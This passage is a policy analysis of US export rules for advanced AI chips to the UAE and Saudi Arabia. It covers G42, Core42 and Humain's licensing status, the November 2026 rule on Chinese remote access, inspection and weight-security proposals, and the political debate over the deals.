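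Selling a majority stake would be a large concession for a group so central to Abu Dhabi's plans and so close to its ruling family. Selling only Core42 would be easier politically and might secure Core42's chip supply while leaving G42 to apply under its own name, although BIS wrote the condition for both companies.

Missing the deadline would not necessarily cut off either company. They could apply to stay on the list, and if they applied by the beginning of March, they would get an answer before the approval expired, given the 30-day and five-day limits. They could also go back to applying for ordinary licences. Chips already in their data centres should be unaffected, because the approval covers exports and transfers, not continued use. Both companies therefore have a reason to take delivery of as many chips as they can before April.

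The deadline matters less for Stargate UAE because its operators, OpenAI and Oracle, have their own approvals with no expiry date. If they are the recipients and end users of the chips, the site can keep expanding even if G42 and Core42 lose their exemption.

### Saudi Arabia is still in the stricter group

Saudi Arabia still appears to be in group D:4, where it was in early 2025. The July rule moved only the UAE, and the summary of BIS's latest chip rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) mentions no change for Saudi Arabia. BIS has no list of approved Saudi companies comparable to the Emirati one, so Humain depends on its November 2025 licence and any others it can obtain.

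The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and gives the Saudi licence requirement a firmer legal basis. BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also began requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion.

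American companies in Saudi Arabia need licences too. Amazon can import chips for a data centre in the UAE without a licence, but it needs one for its AI Zone in Saudi Arabia, as does xAI for any chips it imports for its deal with Humain. In the five newly restricted countries, BIS exempts companies headquartered in the United States if exporters file reports. Its summary lists no such exemption for countries in D:4. The American companies that Humain wants as partners can therefore expand more easily in Abu Dhabi than in Saudi Arabia.

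Saudi Arabia could ask for a rule like the UAE's. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned a general replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, so Saudi Arabia will probably have to negotiate its own terms.

Soliman thinks Humain is seeking outside capital to prepare for a similar arrangement. This is plausible, since foreign shareholders would make Humain look less like an arm of the Saudi state, and a New York listing would require it to disclose more about its business. The simpler explanation is that Humain needs the money. It would still be far from meeting the condition BIS set for G42, because PIF and Saudi Aramco own all of it, and neither the planned listing nor the $2.5 billion data centre fund would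 necessarily give Americans control.

### Chinese customers are now a problem for both companies

Until November 2026, American export rules controlled where chips were located much more than who used them over a network. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Gulf data centre could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not import them, unless the data centre's licence prohibited this.

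The November rule restricts that business. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (group D:5), which includes China. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them, less than 1% of the number of GPUs that Core42 advertises.

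Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres that share work, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work among them. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

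Core42's approved status does not exempt it from this requirement. BIS stated in July that being on the list does not override its separate controls on end uses and end users, and it classed the new rule as one of those controls. Core42 and Humain therefore face the same limit on Chinese customers, although only Humain needs a licence for ordinary purchases.

The UAE also has more to lose from lax enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. That threat is weaker for Saudi Arabia, which is already in D:4, although BIS also mentioned import restrictions and new licence requirements.

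### The same server for four buyers

Suppose an exporter ships identical Nvidia GB300 servers to four buyers in the Gulf in December 2026. None has a Chinese parent or provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. Section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the US export regulations sets the basic licence requirement for AI chips, and Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 is the approved list.

| Buyer | Licence needed? | Provision |
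|---|---|---|
| Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 | Paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 8, which lists G42 and Core42 |
| Amazon's UAE subsidiary | No, with no expiry date | Paragraph (c), which lists American companies and covers their subsidiaries |
| Unlisted Emirati firm | Yes | Section 742.6(a)(6)(iii), which BIS still enforces in the UAE despite its move to A:5 |
| Humain | Yes, though its November 2025 licence may cover the server | Section 742.6(a)(6)(iii), which applies to Saudi Arabia as a D:4 country |

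In the UAE, an unlisted firm needs a licence whoever owns it. Ownership matters in countries where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not otherwise enforce the licence requirement. In guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operate.

Core42 could not buy the server and pass it on to the unlisted firm, because the licence requirement also covers transfers within a country and every end user of the server has to be on the list. Core42 could probably rent time on the server to the firm instead, because BIS has not traditionally treated remote computing as an export.

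## What analysts say about the spread of AI chips through the Gulf

Supporters of the chip sales argue that Gulf money and electricity will give American companies more computing power than they could get at home. Critics argue that the sales use up scarce chips, let Chinese companies rent them, and take away the US government's control over who uses them.

### The case for selling

Patel and colleagues set out much of the supporters' case during the week of Trump's tour. They argued that American data centres were running short of grid power, and that Europe could not make up the difference because it had its own power shortages and slow permitting. The Gulf had cheap energy and plenty of capital. The largest projects had become too expensive for even hyperscalers to fund alone, and many of the 150 or more start-ups renting out GPUs had such weak credit that one interest rate rise could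 end a project. Gulf investors could raise money more cheaply and were more willing to speculate. Patel and colleagues thought Gulf commitments to American AI infrastructure could approach $1 trillion.

The analysts also expected American companies to run most of the chips in the Gulf, as the reported quota of 500,000 a year implied. They called the rest "a tiny portion of the pie", which understates it, since G42 would get a fifth of the quota.

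The other argument is about timing. Huawei makes a rival AI chip, the Ascend, but in 2025 it could not produce enough to sell outside China. If the Gulf states bought American chips first, Huawei would later have to persuade them to switch, which would mean rewriting code and moving huge amounts of data. The Daily Wire quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, making the same case for American technology: "You just want everybody to be building on top of your technology stack."

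Some of the people who make this argument would profit from the sales. David Scott of the Abu Dhabi fund MGX argued at a Washington dinner in June 2026 that a country wins the AI race by making its technology the one everyone already uses, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. Andrew Feldman runs the chip start-up Cerebras, and Core42 sells computing time on its chips. He praised the July 2026 rule for keeping an ally within the American technology ecosystem, The Edge Singapore reported.

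Patel and colleagues gave the deals conditional support, expecting them to pull the Gulf closer to the United States if Washington enforced tight security. Their argument therefore does not necessarily apply to the July 2026 rule, which dropped the security conditions attached to G42's earlier licence.

### The critics

In early 2025, before the deals, CSIS researchers thought Washington could support Microsoft's projects in the UAE but should be wary of endorsing the country's wider AI ambitions. They worried that the Emiratis were hedging by playing the United States and China against each other to get the best chips.

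Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, led the Biden White House's policy on chip exports. He was much more critical of the July 2026 rule. According to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), he predicted that the UAE would become the first real competitor to the United States in computing and a back door for China.

Leber and colleagues' main objection was that the administration got very little for giving away control over compute, which they believed may prove to be one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets. They saw no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia.

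### Smuggling and inspections

Supporters worry least about the risk of diversion. Sacks argued that to prevent it, the government need only "send someone to a datacenter and count the server racks". Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so the 35,000 chips that G42 was allowed to buy in November 2025 would fill fewer than 500 racks, which an inspector could count in an afternoon. The full Abu Dhabi campus, with 2.5 million chips, would need about 35,000 racks.

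Nvidia has suggested using software that reports each chip's location and configuration back to the company, which could pass the information to the US government. Patel and colleagues do not think this is enough, because anyone with physical access to a chip can make it report a false location. They want unannounced inspections and constant recording inside and around the buildings that house the chips.

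The weak point in American oversight is staffing. Il Foglio reported that after the July rule, this oversight would depend more on checks by Commerce Department officials stationed in the UAE. That same week, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that the head of BIS considered its enforcement arm understaffed. Sacks is right that the check is simple, but it only works if BIS has enough staff to carry it out.

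G42 has also built the Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system for American chips. In April 2026 the State Department acknowledged "progress" on it and tied Emirati chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Three months later BIS removed the licence requirement, which had been the most direct way to enforce that link.

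### Chinese customers

A Chinese company has little reason to smuggle chips if it can rent them. It can send its data and code to a Gulf data centre, train a model there and download the result. An inspector counting chips would not detect this, because none would be missing. CSIS raised this problem before the 2025 deals. Leber and colleagues argued that the July 2026 rule made it worse, because the limits on Chinese remote access had been conditions of licences that G42 no longer needed.

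BIS has since dealt with part of that objection, but its November 2026 rule applies only above about 760 H100s. A Chinese customer just below that threshold could still train a modest model or adapt an existing one, but could not realistically build a leading model from scratch. For comparison, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that his company had used about 4,000 GPUs to create its ALLaM model, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands.

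The harder problem is knowing who the customer is. Patel and colleagues propose strict identity checks, like those at banks, for anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing. An operator can look up a customer's owners, find where its parent company is based and check the names against American blacklists. This should catch the Singapore subsidiary of a well-known Chinese company, but probably not a front company with hidden owners or a legitimate customer that resells its computing time.

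Patel and colleagues cite the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, which made most of the processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips because another company, Sophgo, had ordered them. TSMC could face a large fine as a result. If TSMC could miss who the dies were for, a new cloud company in Riyadh could make the same mistake. Humain also has to rely on other companies' checks, because its first customer at Oxagon, Nebius, rents computing power to customers of its own.

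### Stolen models

A trained AI model is stored as a set of numbers called weights. Developers can spend billions of dollars producing them, but the files take up only a few terabytes. A thief who copies them can run the model without knowing how its developer made it. If OpenAI serves its best models from Abu Dhabi, it will presumably have to keep copies of their weights there.

Patel and colleagues recommend four layers of protection:

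- **Network security:** operators isolate customers from one another and hire American specialists to attack the system and find its flaws.
- **Hardware:** weights stay in protected storage that customers' software cannot reach, and operators limit how fast data can leave.
- **Buildings:** inspectors arrive unannounced, and cameras record who enters.
- **Staff:** employers screen employees and train them to recognise bribery and infiltration.

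The speed limit would give the operator much longer to notice a theft. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. The other measures are still needed because a speed limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a drive.

CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre, and G42 and Microsoft told them its security matched normal American commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence to the contrary, but questioned whether commercial standards would be enough in either country to stop state-backed thieves. The Cipher Brief expects Russian intelligence to take an interest in the Abu Dhabi campus, partly because a breach would embarrass the United States.

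CSIS cites reporting that DarkMatter, a company controlled by the UAE state, took part in covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists, and that G42 absorbed much of the company after a scandal in 2019. This history makes it more important who controls the buildings and hires the staff at Stargate UAE. Leber and colleagues add that the July rule left Washington with less information and legal authority there. The risk is smaller for Humain's planned marketplace of open models, because anyone can already download their weights.

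### Extra capacity or fewer chips for America

McGuire disagrees with Patel and colleagues about whether Gulf data centres add to American computing power. The answer depends on whether power or chips are in short supply. A data centre in Abu Dhabi adds capacity if American companies have more chips than they can power at home, but if they have too few chips, each one sent to the Gulf is one fewer for a data centre in Texas.

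In 2025, Patel and colleagues considered power the main bottleneck. By July 2026, TSMC was warning that the chip shortage had no immediate solution, and speakers at the Washington dinner said that a lack of memory chips was increasingly holding back data centres. McGuire's argument that the sales would worsen the shortage and slow American AI development is therefore stronger than it would have been a year earlier. It applies best to chips that G42 and Humain keep for their own clouds, because when OpenAI uses chips in Abu Dhabi, an American company still gets the computing power.

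BIS stated in the Federal Register (2026) that the UAE's new access would not compromise the "U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". The Emiratis cite their US investments as evidence. According to the Business Council, the UAE and its partners have committed to building 5.7 GW of computing capacity in the United States, slightly more than the full Abu Dhabi campus. If they build it, the United States will gain buildings, power supplies and capital, but the data centres will also need chips, so they will not ease the chip shortage.

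The war has also weakened the economic case. Leber and colleagues cite a model, published by two of them, in which connecting a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and two years in the United States. They then assume a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance worth 0.5% of the investment. The delay would more than erase the UAE's two-month lead, and under these assumptions building there would probably be less profitable than in the United States.

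### Ties to China

G42's past is the main reason critics distrust its promises. In late 2023, American officials reportedly worried that the company might have given China access to advanced AI technology and Americans' genetic data, according to Fortune (2023). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company handled data carefully and could not work with both sides. G42 then sold its holdings in the Chinese companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor. Microsoft employees told CSIS they had watched G42 remove and discard Huawei equipment.

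CSIS still had doubts, partly because of the transfer of the holdings to Lunate. Its researchers also found it odd that China had not complained publicly, since it had retaliated when other countries removed Chinese hardware. They noted that e&, the state telecoms company that now sells computing with Core42, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 covering energy-efficient networks and data centres. Emirati officials told them that the UAE was cutting ties with China only in AI and other sensitive technology. China remained the country's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023.

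The most serious allegation against G42 came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on a 2022 American intelligence assessment that the company had passed technology to Huawei and that China then used it to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Il Foglio reported that G42 called the allegation false and defamatory. If the assessment is right, the transfer took place before G42 removed its Chinese equipment, so it is better evidence of the company's past judgement than of its current controls.

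Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied to the critics on 19 July 2026. According to 蕃新聞's *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026), he said that G42 had built its security measures with help from the US government and Microsoft, and that the UAE's new status would not lead it to relax them. He called the measures a "gold standard". Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported a G42 spokesperson using the same phrase in October 2025, while the company was seeking licences. His promise to keep the measures voluntarily does not address the concern of Leber and colleagues that Washington could no longer enforce them through licences, though he may well be right about the measures themselves.

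Humain made its own promise in October 2025, while it was waiting for a licence. Amin told American officials that the company would not buy Huawei equipment, and said publicly that he would "never do that", according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The pledge covers Huawei hardware but not Chinese AI models. In September 2026 Humain released humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese start-up MiniMax, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*. Saudi Aramco, which now owns 49% of Humain, has spoken openly about using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Fortune (2025) reported.

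Using a Chinese model weakens the argument that selling American chips ties a country to American technology, because the chips can run Chinese software. It does not break the pledge or give China any chips. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department employee now at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, sees China's cheap open models as a new version of "the Huawei strategy", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Amin wants Humain to be a "Switzerland" for open models, hosting models from both sides.

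### MGX and the Trump family's cryptocurrency company

Critics also suspect that the UAE obtained its favourable treatment through business with the president's family. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance and paid in USD1, a stablecoin. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, which for USD1 is one dollar. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, issues USD1. Issuers of such coins typically invest the dollars they receive and keep the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year while the coins stayed in circulation.

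Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July 2026 rule "corrupt". According to a CNBC report, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), she objected to BIS's promise to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX and to G42's licence-free access. She said that Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with that deal. She wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify about the rule.

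The administration defends the decision on security grounds. Besides the defence partnership and the UAE's help in the war with Iran, BIS cited the country's commitment to effective export controls, according to Baker McKenzie. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the administration valued Emirati investments in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

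CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the World Liberty deals had influenced it, but nobody would expect a regulation to record such influence. The stated reasons are real and could explain better treatment for the UAE as a country, but they explain less well why BIS singled out one investment fund. Leber and colleagues expected political scrutiny to intensify if Congress changed hands in the November midterms, which the Democrats won. The new Congress will meet in January 2027, three months before the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires.

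### Does the rivalry help Washington?

Competition between two rich buyers for the same American chips should, in theory, give Washington a strong bargaining position. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, recommended using chip exports to limit buyers' relations with China. CSIS described similar thinking in the Biden administration, which assumed that foreign governments would accept demanding conditions to get the best technology. The same logic applies to the Emirati–Saudi rivalry, though neither was writing specifically about it, because each country has more reason to accept conditions if the other might get ahead.

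Events up to November 2025 fit that view. G42 gave up Chinese hardware and investments, Humain promised to avoid Huawei, and the Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges before the department authorised any chips. But G42 made its concessions before Humain existed, so they reflect its need for American chips, not competition with the Saudis.

Leber and colleagues argue that the rivalry now works against Washington. They expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to demand what the UAE received, and doubt that the United States can keep favouring one partner over the others. Washington seems to feel some pressure to treat the two companies alike, since its November 2025 licences gave both the same ceiling on the same day.

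But almost five months later, the administration has not matched the July concession for Saudi Arabia, and Humain still needs licences. Washington can therefore still ask for Saudi commitments in return for easing the licensing requirement, such as limits on Chinese AI suppliers or outside inspections of Humain's data centres. Saudi negotiators, however, can point to the Emirati terms and ask why they should agree to more. Washington has more leverage over G42, at least until April 2027, because the company has to satisfy BIS or lose its exemption.
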